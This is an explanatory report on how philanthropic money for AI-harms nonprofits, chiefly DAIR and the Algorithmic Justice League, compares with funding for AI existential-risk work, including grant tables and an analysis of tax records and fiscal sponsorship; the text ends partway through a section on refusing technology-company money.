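# Philanthropic funding of AI harms organizations compared with AI existential-risk funding

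## The two kinds of AI nonprofit and how their grants are recorded

Two groups of nonprofits study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and they get their money from different donors. AI harms organizations work mainly on damage that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Existential-risk organizations work on the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

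The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021, is an AI harms organization. In *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*, Code for Science and Society announced DAIR's launch and cited a project by the DAIR fellow Raesetje Sefala, who used satellite images to track racial segregation in South African neighborhoods over time. The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), which has campaigned against AI harms since 2016, is another AI harms organization. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an existential-risk organization, and its annual tax return, *Form 990* (2025), gives its purpose as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". A typical project of existential-risk organizations is the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, signed by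 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

AI harms organizations depend mainly on long-established US foundations, above all the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation. Existential-risk funding comes mostly from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

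The usual labels, "present harms" and "existential risk", fit the work only roughly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. AI ethics is the academic field that studies present harms, and "AI safety" is what researchers and funders often call work on existential risk. Injustice and facial recognition came up almost only in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. But both fields worked on unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, AI systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect and, increasingly, malicious use.

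Some people work in both AI safety and AI ethics, though how many depends on where one draws the line between the fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 conference papers and found that more than four in five collaborations stayed inside one field. Yet 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. The study scored papers by keywords, and a single match from the other field's list was enough to count as mixed, so the figure may reflect shared vocabulary as much as shared work.

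Organizations also don't fit neatly into the two categories. The Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, has also worked on autonomous weapons, a much less speculative danger. The word "present" is also misleading because it suggests that the disagreement is about timing. People who work on existential risk generally expect the danger within years or decades. Their critics doubt that it is real, or that anyone can know how large it is.

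Funders' own terms also make the two kinds of work harder to tell apart. Humanity AI, a joint initiative of ten US foundations, lists "security" among its five priorities, and MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* illustrates the term with driverless cars and automated credit decisions. A search of grant records for "AI security" or "AI safety" would therefore return some of each kind of work. Sorting grants by the recipient's main work and the funder's stated purpose is safer, though some grants will still fall between the two kinds.

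### How a foundation grant works

A foundation can fund an organization as a whole or a specific part of its work. General operating support, which some funders call core support, is money the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, including salaries, rent, a lawyer, or a study not planned when the grant began. A project grant must be spent on a stated purpose. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, gave money for DAIR "toward the costs of developing a new AI research center".

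In its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, Coefficient Giving tells holders of restricted grants to request an extension or return any money left when the work ends. It also typically limits indirect expenses, meaning shared costs such as administration, to 15 percent of direct costs for recipients other than universities. Under that limit, a project with $200,000 of direct costs would bring in at most $30,000 for indirect expenses. A restricted grant can therefore be worth less to its recipient than an unrestricted grant of the same size, and a small organization with only project grants may struggle to pay for shared costs such as bookkeeping.

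Many new groups cannot easily take a foundation's money in their own name, because they are not yet registered charities with tax-exempt status. They turn to a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages grants on their behalf. As Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) explains, the sponsor may also do the bookkeeping and provide other administrative support. The law firm Adler & Colvin, in *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012), distinguishes several arrangements, two of which matter for tracing grants:

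- In direct sponsorship ("Model A") the project becomes part of the sponsor. Its leader works as the sponsor's employee or volunteer, and the sponsor has full authority over the spending.
- In re-grant sponsorship ("Model C") the project stays outside. The sponsor collects donations for it and passes them on as grants, for which the project must account.

In both cases the sponsor legally controls the money, and foundations list the sponsor as the grantee. Code for Science and Society, a nonprofit that supports open-source and public-interest technology, has sponsored both DAIR and AJL.

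Foundations also give jointly through pooled funds and aligned grants, which are easy to confuse. In a pooled fund, several donors put money into one account and decide together who gets it. A foundation makes an aligned grant directly from its own budget and counts it toward a shared pledge. Humanity AI uses both. Its fiscal sponsor, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, is a charity that runs programs for other donors and manages the pooled fund, while the member foundations make aligned grants across their own portfolios.

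A donor's payment into the pool and the pool's later grants appear in separate records. Packard Foundation's *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors* page has a single 60-month entry for Humanity AI, with Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors as the recipient. When the pool grants that money to a research group, a total that includes both records counts the same dollars twice, an error that Candid's *3 pitfalls to avoid when analyzing the dollars going to your cause* warns against. Aligned grants pose a harder problem because a foundation may count toward the pledge a grant that it would have made anyway, and an ordinary grant record would not show this.

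### Reading a grant record

A record in the Ford Foundation's database lists a grantee, a purpose, a total amount, an approval date, a start date and an end date. The grantee can be a different organization from the one the money was for. In August 2023 Ford approved core support for AJL and DAIR, but both records list Code for Science and Society as the grantee, and only the purpose line shows which organization the money was for. By April 2025 DAIR was a grantee in its own name, as Ford Foundation's *General Support* record shows, so a search for only "DAIR" or only "Code for Science and Society" finds just part of DAIR's grant history.

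A grant's start date can come before its approval date. Ford approved that 2025 grant in April with a start date in January, whereas DAIR's 2023 grant began two months after approval. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* page lists the year of the award and its length, one year and ten months, but no start or end date.

The total in such a record is the approved amount, which is the full grant even if the foundation pays it over several years. Dividing it by the length of the grant in years gives the annualized amount. (For MacArthur's grant of one year and ten months, the divisor is 1.83, not 2.) Which amount is used can change which group appears better funded in a given year. Suppose that in January 2023 a foundation approves $900,000 for Group A over three years, while another donor gives Group B $400,000 for one year and renews the grant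 each January.

| Grant and method of counting | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, all in the year of approval | $900,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Group A, annualized | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Group B, by either method | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

Counting grants when they are approved shows Group A raising more than twice as much as Group B in 2023 and then losing all its funding. Annualized amounts put Group B ahead by $100,000 every year. Both methods give the same totals over the full three years, $900,000 for Group A and $1.2 million for Group B, but they can differ when the comparison covers a single year or ends partway through a grant. Approved amounts suit questions about donors, such as how much they committed in a given year. Annualized amounts are a better measure of what an organization had to run on, although they assume even spending, which few organizations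 manage. Some Coefficient Giving awards have no end date, so they can't be annualized.

A third method counts money when the funder pays it. The funder might pay the $900,000 as $500,000 in the first year and $200,000 in each of the next two, which matches neither row for Group A. Candid, a US nonprofit, compiles the largest collection cited here, about three million grants a year. Its *Grants data fact sheet* says that most entries are amounts paid. When a funder supplies the approved amount instead, Candid records the whole sum in the year of approval. A total that mixes both kinds of entry has no clear meaning.

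### Public sources and their gaps

Researchers who trace this money rely mainly on the databases that foundations publish on their websites and the tax returns that US nonprofits must file.

The databases are quick and fairly detailed, but each funder sets its own rules. According to Ford Foundation's *Grants database FAQs*, Ford's database covers only active grants and adds each one after its first payment. For older grants, the foundation refers readers to its annual reports and tax returns. However, Ford Foundation's *Grants Database* states that it includes all grants since 2006. Because the two pages conflict, the absence of an old grant is poor evidence that Ford never made it.

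Coefficient Giving's databases contain the "vast majority" of its grants, by its own account in *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving. Staff usually add an entry within a few months, sometimes combine similar grants into one, and in rare cases withhold a grant because publicity could endanger the recipient or undermine its work. Until mid-2025 they also wrote a short summary page for most grants. Without those summaries it is harder for an outsider to judge whether a recent grant concerns existential risk or some nearer problem. Compilations by third parties can lag further: one user of the *EA Grants Database*, a website that collects grants by funders in the effective altruism movement, found no Coefficient Giving grants after September although the funder's own pages had newer ones. (Effective altruists try to work out where a donation does the most good, and many of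 them give priority to existential risk.)

Tax returns are slower to appear, but the law requires them. Private foundations file Form 990-PF, which lists the grants they paid and those they approved for future payment, and public charities list their grants on Schedule I of Form 990, as funder-graph's *Methodology* sets out. Filings take between six months and two years to reach Candid, which regards a year's US data as complete about two years after the year ends. As of December 2026, the latest year that could be complete is 2024, and claims about 2025 or 2026 rely largely on what funders have chosen to announce.

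The payer named on a return may also be unfamiliar, because Coefficient Giving LLC, which employs most of the staff, generally does not pay grants itself. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how it recommends grants to other bodies, including the Good Ventures Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, which check the recipient and send the money. At the last two, it uses donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor proposes grants. A researcher who searched only for Coefficient Giving as the payer would miss much of its spending.

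Fiscal sponsorship leaves a larger gap in the public record. A sponsored project files no return of its own, so its income, salaries and reserves are combined with the sponsor's totals. Siviq's *Timnit Gebru* page, an index of tax filings by name, lists DAIR's founder on Code for Science and Society's returns for 2022 and 2023 and on a DAIR return only for 2024. A tax practitioner told Thomson Reuters, for *Strong Recordkeeping Key Amid Form 990 Changes, Tax Pro Says*, that sponsored projects do not necessarily appear on the sponsor's Form 990 at all. Funders don't always name the project in their own records either. The Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, found that many large private foundations do, but that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors named only the sponsor in 2022.

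These omissions can carry over into national statistics. To avoid double counting, Candid excludes from its overall totals any grant to an organization that itself makes grants. If a sponsor makes grants to some projects and runs others in-house, money for the in-house projects can go uncounted because no later grant records it. When a record describes a grant's purpose only vaguely, Candid classifies the grant by its recipient, so a grant for a sponsored AI project is classified under the sponsor's field of work.

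The US Treasury announced in 2026 that it would revise Form 990, with fiscal sponsorship among its targets, but it had not specified which parts of the form would require more information, according to PwC's *Treasury announces new Form 990 transparency initiative*. TSNE, itself a fiscal sponsor, objects in *IRS Plans to Overhaul Form 990 Reporting Requirements* that sponsors already file public returns and undergo audits. They do, but an audit of the sponsor does not show outsiders what one project received.

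Gifts from individuals are the hardest to find. According to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, a public charity generally need not disclose its contributors' names, whereas a private foundation must. A wealthy donor who gives through a foundation therefore leaves a public record, but a gift made directly to a charity may leave none unless the donor or the charity announces it. Both groups of nonprofits receive gifts from individuals, but existential-risk funding relies more on personal technology fortunes, so the published record probably misses more of it.

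## The Distributed AI Research Institute's grants since 2021

Timnit Gebru launched DAIR on December 2, 2021, a year after she left Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team. Google managers had asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said the company then fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned. She wanted the institute to be free of Big Tech's influence, so it needed funding from elsewhere.

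### The founding $3.7 million

DAIR's launch release, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), lists four funders: the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and the Kapor Center, which promotes racial equity in the technology industry. The release gives no amounts. SiliconANGLE's same-day news report, *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021), puts the total funding at $3.7 million and adds a fifth funder, the Rockefeller Foundation.

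The Rockefeller Foundation did not announce its grant until March 28, 2022. Its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022) gives the sum as "nearly $200,000". The foundation's website lists the grant under 2021, so Rockefeller had probably approved the money before DAIR's launch but not yet publicized it. Neither DAIR's release nor the launch notice from Code for Science and Society, its fiscal sponsor, mentions Rockefeller. DAIR's release includes a statement from the head of each of the four funders it lists, and Rockefeller may not have been ready to supply one. The omission makes little difference to the total, since Rockefeller gave only about 5 percent of it.

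Ford and MacArthur provided more than half of the grant money. Ford approved $1 million in October 2021, for use until March 2024, according to the Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. Ford classed the grant as "Social Bond", apparently a reference to the $1 billion of bonds it sold in 2020 to increase its giving during the pandemic. MacArthur gave another $1 million over two years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* page.

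If the press total is right, Kapor and Open Society together gave about $1.5 million of DAIR's founding money, the amount left after the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller grants. Their individual amounts are not public. *Code for Science and Society*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, the Capital Research Center's website on nonprofits, puts Open Society's grants to DAIR's sponsor at $1.25 million since 2021, though that sum may include money for other projects. If Open Society paid DAIR only through the sponsor, its founding gift was at most $1.25 million, and Kapor's was at least about $250,000.

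### The grants on public record

The Ford Foundation renewed its support for DAIR in August 2023 with a $1.1 million grant, listed under the same title as the 2021 grant but classed as "Regular". The new grant came from Ford's ordinary budget, while the 2021 grant had come from its one-off bond money. MacArthur added $450,000 in 2023, also through DAIR's sponsor.

The newest Ford grant has a narrower purpose. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative* gives $1 million over three years to a cooperative venture of African language-technology startups. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* page lists the participants as Khaya AI, Lesan AI, Algorine, Ghana NLP, Lelapa and DAIR itself. On the same page, Gebru and her colleagues argue that large general-purpose models serve most of the world's languages badly and draw investment away from small firms with local products. MacArthur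 Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* describes the federation's work, which includes developing translation tools. Ford's entry does not divide the $1 million between DAIR and the startups, so DAIR may not keep all of it.

DAIR was also among the first grantees of Humanity AI. It received $500,000 in May 2026 to connect researchers who work with their own communities, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

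| Approved | Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Ford Foundation | $1,000,000 | October 2021 to March 2024 | Core support |
| 2021 | MacArthur Foundation | $1,000,000 | 2 years | Flexible support |
| 2021, announced March 2022 | Rockefeller Foundation | Nearly $200,000 | Not published | Developing the research center |
| By December 2021 | Kapor Center | Not published | Not published | Launch funding |
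| By December 2021 | Open Society Foundations | Not published | Not published | Launch funding |
| August 2023 | Ford Foundation | $1,100,000 | October 2023 to September 2025 | Core support |
| 2023 | MacArthur Foundation | $450,000 | 11 months | Flexible support |
| April 2025 | Ford Foundation | $1,250,000 | January 2025 to September 2026 | General support |
| 2025 | MacArthur Foundation | $800,000 | 22 months | General operating support |
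| July 2025 | Ford Foundation | $1,000,000 | August 2025 to July 2028 | Huniki Federation |
| May 2026 | Humanity AI | $500,000 | Not published | Connecting community researchers |

The nine grants with a published amount total about $7.3 million. Ford gave $4.35 million of that and MacArthur $2.25 million. Roughly $5.6 million, or 77 percent, was general operating support.

MacArthur's 2025 grant may not have been new money. InfluenceWatch lists a single MacArthur grant of $1.25 million for DAIR in 2023, which is the sum of the $450,000 and $800,000 grants in MacArthur's current records. Their periods, 11 and 22 months, also fit a single 33-month grant. The simplest explanation is that MacArthur approved 33 months of support through the sponsor, then ended that grant early and reissued the balance once DAIR could receive money itself. If so, MacArthur's total would be the same, but its last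 new commitment to DAIR would date from 2023, and adding the old $1.25 million entry to the 2025 grant would count $800,000 twice.

### From sponsored project to charity

DAIR launched as a project of its fiscal sponsor, Code for Science and Society, and planned to incorporate separately later. Gebru was on the sponsor's payroll, which fits direct ("Model A") sponsorship. Siviq lists her pay as $177,250 on the sponsor's 2022 return and $183,311 on its 2023 return.

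DAIR became a separate California nonprofit in March 2024 but had no activity before July. The changeover to the new nonprofit probably came around the end of that year. DAIR's return lists Gebru's pay as $3,749, about one week's salary at her earlier rate. Form 990 reports individual pay by calendar year even when the return covers a different twelve months, so this figure is for 2024 and suggests that she joined DAIR's own payroll in the last days of December. Ford's first grant in DAIR's name started in January 2025.

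When DAIR became independent, Gebru gained formal control that a sponsored project does not have. The return, which Siviq republishes, lists three board members, who are Gebru, the information scholar Safiya Noble (chair) and the engineer Ciira wa Maina (secretary and treasurer). Noble and wa Maina had advised DAIR since its launch. Gebru may appoint up to four directors at her discretion, and the board needs her written consent to change the bylaws that protect this right.

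DAIR also took on its own administrative costs. In its first active year, it spent $100,403 on accounting, $48,399 on legal fees and $12,152 on insurance. Management and general costs made up 21 percent of spending, programs 74 percent and fundraising 5 percent.

### The first year's accounts

In its first active tax year, from July 2024 to June 2025, DAIR took in $7.13 million, almost all of it from contributions, and spent $1.70 million. It had planned at its launch to earn consulting fees, but its programs brought in $2,396 that year.

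DAIR reported no employees on the return because it leases its staff from Insperity, which acts as their employer for payroll and tax purposes. It spent $646,151 on salaries and benefits, and $693,150 on outside services other than accounting and legal work, including $244,916 for research fellows and $227,132 for program consultants. DAIR also reported 15 people working outside the United States, including seven in sub-Saharan Africa and four in Europe, and spent $470,661 on work abroad, over a quarter of its budget.

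DAIR's headcount is harder to determine. In November 2025 its website had profiles of 24 people, but they included student interns, professors at other universities and fellows with jobs elsewhere. Some profiles were also out of date, with Noble and wa Maina still listed as advisers months after they had joined the board.

The $1.70 million may understate DAIR's annual running costs. If staff moved over only in late December, the return covers about six months of DAIR's own payroll. But DAIR recorded $198,191 in pay for officers and key employees, close to a full year's salary for Gebru, the only paid officer listed, so it may have reimbursed the sponsor for the earlier months. Because the return doesn't show whether it did, $1.70 million is best read as a minimum.

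Ford's and MacArthur's grants account for at most $2.05 million of the $7.11 million in contributions DAIR received this year. DAIR uses accrual accounting, which generally records a multi-year grant in full when the donor commits to it, so all of Ford's $1.25 million and MacArthur's $800,000 could fall in this year. Ford approved the Huniki grant in July 2025, just after the year closed. At least $5 million therefore came from other sources, and the public copy of the return omits donors' names.

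The return also includes a test of whether DAIR has broad support. For this test, the IRS asks a charity to add up the part of each large private donor's giving that exceeds 2 percent of the charity's total support, or about $142,500 per donor in DAIR's case. Money from governments and publicly supported charities is exempt. DAIR reported a total of $2.64 million. Ford's and MacArthur's 2025 grants would account for at most $1.77 million of that, so at least $870,000 came from grants or donations missing from the table, made either by other private donors or by the same two foundations.

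Most of the remaining contributions, perhaps $4 million, must have come from exempt bodies or from smaller gifts. Code for Science and Society is a public charity, and it would normally hand over a departing project's unspent money. It could have afforded to transfer $4 million, since its assets were $22 million in June 2024, according to ProPublica, which publishes nonprofits' tax filings. But DAIR's known fundraising before the move was only about $5.25 million, from the founding $3.7 million and two grants in 2023. DAIR would have had to save about three-quarters of that while paying staff for three years. More likely, DAIR received several million dollars, before or after the move, from donors who have not announced their gifts.

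### Dependence on Ford and MacArthur

Ford and MacArthur supplied 90 percent of DAIR's published grant amounts, and Ford alone supplied 60 percent. Adding the missing $1.5 million of founding money lowers their joint share to 75 percent. The unexplained $5 million could lower it further, although any part that the sponsor transferred may have come from Ford and MacArthur. The two foundations are clearly DAIR's largest known donors, but 90 percent is probably too high an estimate of its dependence on them. Both are also founding partners of Humanity AI, as is Kapor, so the 2026 grant does not bring in a wholly new set of donors.

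Annualized, the three grants of 2025 come to about $1.5 million a year.

| 2025 grant | Approved amount | Length in months | Annualized amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation, general support | $1,250,000 | 21 | $714,000 |
| MacArthur Foundation, general operating support | $800,000 | 22 | $436,000 |
| Ford Foundation, Huniki Federation | $1,000,000 | 36 | $333,000 |
| Total | $3,050,000 | | $1,484,000 |

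The two general grants together provide $1.15 million a year, equal to about two-thirds of DAIR's reported spending. Ford's general grant alone equals 42 percent. DAIR cannot use the Huniki money for its other research.

Ford's general grant to DAIR ended in September 2026, and Ford's database showed no renewal by early December. That is weak evidence that Ford has stopped funding DAIR, since grants can appear in the database months after they start. MacArthur's 22-month grant, if it began in 2025, ends between October 2026 and autumn 2027. The $500,000 from Humanity AI would replace 70 percent of Ford's annualized general support if DAIR spent it in one year, or 35 percent a year if DAIR spent it over two.

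DAIR has reserves to cover a gap in funding. In June 2025 it held $4.49 million in net assets without donor restrictions, enough for about two and a half years at the reported rate of spending, or a little over one year if the true annual cost is twice as high. It held another $938,000 with donor restrictions. The Huniki grant, which runs until July 2028, is the only one in the table with a published end date that has not passed.

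## The Algorithmic Justice League's grants since 2019

AJL uses research, art and campaigning to make AI harms better known and to press companies and governments to prevent them. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded it in 2016 after face-tracking software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *The Coded Gaze*.

AJL's largest known funders are also Ford and MacArthur, but its finances are harder to trace than DAIR's because it was still a sponsored project in 2026. Since 2019 AJL has had four fiscal sponsors.

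### Ford's six grants

The Ford Foundation approved its earliest published grant to AJL in June 2019, providing $212,000 of core support for one year. In 2020 it approved $200,000, split between two records. It approved $121,330 in April through YarnLabs, AJL's sponsor at the time, and $78,670 in August for the same purpose through New Venture Fund.

YarnLabs decided to close that year, which probably explains the split. Ford seems to have approved $200,000 in the spring, then reduced the grant to the amount YarnLabs had already received and sent the rest to the new sponsor. YarnLabs's tax return fits this account. According to Siviq's *Yarnlabs Inc* page, YarnLabs took in $146,730 in contributions in 2020, only $400 more than the sum of Ford's $121,330 and a $25,000 MacArthur grant for AJL.

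The Ford Foundation's later grants were larger and longer. In May 2021 it approved $570,000 for five years and classed the grant as "Social Bond", like DAIR's first grant. A three-year grant of $1.33 million followed in August 2023, and in October 2025 the foundation approved $710,144 for two years. The six grants total $3,022,144, or about $2.94 million if a count misses the August 2020 record.

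The 2021 and 2023 grants together gave AJL an average of about $557,000 a year while both ran. The 2025 grant averages $355,000 a year, 36 percent less.

| Period | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | 2025 grant | Ford total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to June 2023 | $114,000 | – | – | $114,000 |
| July 2023 to August 2025 | $114,000 | $443,000 | – | $557,000 |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | $114,000 | $443,000 | $355,000 | $912,000 |
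| April to June 2026 | – | $443,000 | $355,000 | $798,000 |
| July 2026 to August 2027 | – | – | $355,000 | $355,000 |

No later Ford grant to AJL has come to light, but the drop in funding in July 2026 may be smaller than it appears in the table. The 2025 grant began ten months before the 2023 grant ended, so AJL could have spent the older money first. If it had spent evenly until September 2025, it would have had about $1.15 million left across the three Ford grants. That would cover $573,000 a year until August 2027, slightly more than before.

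This calculation assumes that the 2025 grant was new money, but Ford may have moved an unspent balance to AJL's new sponsor, as it apparently did in 2020. AJL had changed sponsors again, from Code for Science and Society to Allied Media Projects, and $710,144 is an oddly exact sum for a new award. However, Ford still lists the 2023 grant at its full $1.33 million, whereas it seems to have reduced the April 2020 record to the amount YarnLabs kept. A full transfer would also mean that AJL had spent only about $620,000 of the 2023 grant in 26 months. The 2025 grant may have combined an old balance with new money. If the whole sum was a transfer, Ford's true total is $2.31 million.

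The $557,000 figure has a similar weakness. Ford lists New Venture Fund as the grantee of the 2021 grant until March 2026, but AJL had moved to Code for Science and Society by the summer of 2023. If AJL had spent that grant's $570,000 by then, the grant was worth about $253,000 a year, and Ford's support after the move was $443,000 a year. The drop to $355,000 would then be 20 percent.

### MacArthur and the other foundations

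MacArthur began with small grants for particular projects. MacArthur Foundation's *YarnLabs* page lists $45,000 in 2019 for a study and white paper on how to build image datasets of people, and $25,000 in 2020 for the AJL team to attend the Sundance Film Festival, where *Coded Bias*, a documentary featuring its work, premiered. Later in 2020 MacArthur switched to flexible support with a two-year grant through New Venture Fund. The size of that grant is unclear because MacArthur Foundation's *New Venture Fund* page gives only a combined figure for the sponsor, $29.47 million between 2011 and 2020.

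In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation gave AJL $250,000 for one year. MacArthur's *Allied Media Projects* page lists two later grants, both flexible, of $250,000 for six months in 2025 and $500,000 for two years in 2026. The 2026 grant provides $250,000 a year, more than the $202,000 drop in Ford's annualized support. Ford and MacArthur together now give AJL about $605,000 a year, roughly half of what the same foundations' two general grants to DAIR provided in 2025.

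Two other funders have published the size of their grants to AJL. The Heising-Simons Foundation, a California family foundation, gave $400,000 of flexible support in 2023. The money came from its CEO Fund, as part of what the foundation called a new line of grants on technology and society. Democracy Fund, a US foundation that supports democratic institutions, lists a $175,000 grant for October 2021 to March 2023 in its *Grants Database*. It classed the grant as "Project", but it uses the same label for other sponsored groups, so the term may refer to AJL's legal status rather than a limit on how AJL could spend the money.

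In 2020 the Rockefeller Foundation made a grant through New Venture Fund for an "Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty", a platform where people could report harm done by algorithms. Buolamwini and the researcher Camille François conceived it at Rockefeller's conference center in Bellagio, Italy. They borrowed the idea from software security, where companies pay outsiders who find and report flaws. The project became Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH), which Buolamwini and François led with the designer Sasha Costanza-Chock. In 2025 MacArthur described a harms reporting tool as one of AJL's three areas of work.

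YarnLabs stated on its 2020 return that it had helped AJL obtain grants for 2020 and 2021 from MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which mainly funds scientific research. The return confirms that Sloan was a funder but does not give an amount. It probably does not refer to a second Rockefeller grant, since the Ford and MacArthur money accounts for nearly all of YarnLabs's contributions that year. These records do not list Kapor or Open Society, which both helped to launch DAIR, as funders of AJL.

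| Approved | Funder | Amount | Period | Fiscal sponsor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Ford | $212,000 | May 2019 to April 2020 | YarnLabs | Core support |
| 2019 | MacArthur | $45,000 | 6 months | YarnLabs | Study of image datasets |
| 2020 | MacArthur | $25,000 | 2 months | YarnLabs | Sundance premiere |
| April 2020 | Ford | $121,330 | May 2020 to April 2021 | YarnLabs | Core support |
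| August 2020 | Ford | $78,670 | August 2020 to July 2021 | New Venture Fund | Core support |
| 2020 | MacArthur | Not confirmed | 2 years | New Venture Fund | Flexible support |
| 2020 | Rockefeller | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | New Venture Fund | Platform for reporting harms |
| By 2020 | Sloan | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| May 2021 | Ford | $570,000 | April 2021 to March 2026 | New Venture Fund | Core support |
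| 2021 | Democracy Fund | $175,000 | October 2021 to March 2023 | New Venture Fund | Research on algorithmic bias |
| August 2023 | Ford | $1,330,000 | July 2023 to June 2026 | Code for Science and Society | Core support |
| 2023 | MacArthur | $250,000 | 1 year | Code for Science and Society | Flexible support |
| 2023 | Heising-Simons | $400,000 | Not confirmed | Code for Science and Society | Flexible support |
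| 2025 | MacArthur | $250,000 | 6 months | Allied Media Projects | Flexible support |
| October 2025 | Ford | $710,144 | September 2025 to August 2027 | Allied Media Projects | Core support |
| 2026 | MacArthur | $500,000 | 2 years | Allied Media Projects | Flexible support |

The 13 grants with confirmed amounts total about $4.67 million. Ford gave 65 percent of that and MacArthur 23 percent. Together they gave 88 percent, close to their 90 percent share of DAIR's published grants. About 95 percent of the money was core or flexible support. Treating the 2025 grant as a transfer would by itself lower Ford's share to 58 percent, and including the three grants of unknown size would also lower it.

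### Four fiscal sponsors

YarnLabs, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sponsored only AJL and one other project, the Knowledge Futures Group, so its tax returns are the closest AJL has to public accounts. According to Siviq, YarnLabs received $2.34 million in contributions in 2019 and spent $1.89 million. AJL's known grants that year, from Ford and MacArthur, came to $257,000, or 11 percent of the contributions. The rest may have gone to the Knowledge Futures Group, or AJL may have had other donors, whose names the public copy of the return omits.

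In 2020 YarnLabs spent $1.69 million, mostly from reserves, before the closure ended both sponsorships. AJL cannot have spent more than YarnLabs's total in either year, but that is a very loose limit for a project with a few hundred thousand dollars of known grants.

AJL's next sponsor, New Venture Fund, was much larger. MacArthur alone had used it for projects on the US census, nuclear weapons and climate policy, among many others, so its total income is not a useful guide to AJL's income. AJL then moved to Code for Science and Society, which also sponsored DAIR. When the new sponsor announced the arrangement, Buolamwini said it would help AJL connect with other groups working on AI harms. The announcement gave no reason for leaving New Venture Fund.

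By the autumn of 2025, AJL had moved to Allied Media Projects, a Detroit nonprofit with more than 120 projects. MacArthur granted this sponsor $2.71 million in 2025 and 2026, of which $750,000, or 28 percent, was for AJL. The largest grant, $1.7 million, was for the sponsor's own general operations. Counting all of the sponsor's grants as AJL's would therefore give a total more than three times what MacArthur gave AJL.

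Of the $4.67 million, about $403,000 went through YarnLabs, $824,000 through New Venture Fund, $1.98 million through Code for Science and Society and $1.46 million through Allied Media Projects. These are the amounts the foundations approved. AJL may have received less, because fiscal sponsors usually keep part of a project's income as a fee. AJL's rates are not public, but a hypothetical 10 percent fee would leave it with just under $1.2 million of the $1.33 million grant from Ford.

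### AJL's budget and other income

The grants give a rough minimum for AJL's income in some years. If MacArthur's one-year grant had started by July 2023, it and Ford's two grants provided money at a rate of about $807,000 a year in the second half of 2023. The Heising-Simons grant would raise this to $1.2 million if it lasted one year, or $1.0 million if it lasted two. The known grants approved in 2023 total $1.98 million. None are recorded for 2024, when AJL still had Ford money to spend.

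None of this shows how much AJL spends, how many people it employs, or what reserves it holds. AJL may also have unannounced donors, as DAIR apparently does, so its dependence on Ford and MacArthur is probably lower than 88 percent.

AJL's income from other sources is almost undocumented. YarnLabs reported $10,674 in program fees in 2019 and $27,065 in 2020 but did not divide them between its two projects. Even if AJL earned all of the 2020 fees, they came to less than a seventh of the $200,000 that Ford approved that year. The grant databases and YarnLabs's returns list no gift to AJL from an individual or a company, but a gift made through a sponsor could easily leave no public record.

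## Refusing money from technology companies

The grant records of DAIR and AJL list no gift from a large technology company, but this does not show that either has a rule against such gifts. The AI Now Institute, a third AI harms organization, has the clearest written refusal. It is a policy research group founded in 2017.

The AI Now Institute states on its website that, "as of mid-2022", it operates independently and does not accept funding from corporate donors, including technology companies. The rule may have begun then or earlier. AI Now describes it as what it "currently" does, which does not commit it to the rule permanently. AI Now relies on foundation grants and does not mention the private fortunes of technology founders in its rule.

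DAIR made no comparable commitment at its launch. In its release, DAIR promised research "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence" but did not specify whose money it would refuse. On its *How we are supported* page, DAIR credits its founding funders and invites inquiries about larger donations without excluding any kind of donor.

Gebru has come closer to a refusal in interviews. In Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), she called for separating the incentives in AI research from companies and the military, and added that "the funding needs to come from a different place". Her comments concern funding for the whole field and do not commit DAIR to refusing company money. AJL has no known public statement on company money. Both groups may turn down such money privately, but outsiders can't tell whether they refused offers or never received any.

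### Gebru's argument

Gebru gave her reasons in a 2021 op-ed for the Guardian, which Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* quotes. With her other remarks from that period, the argument runs:

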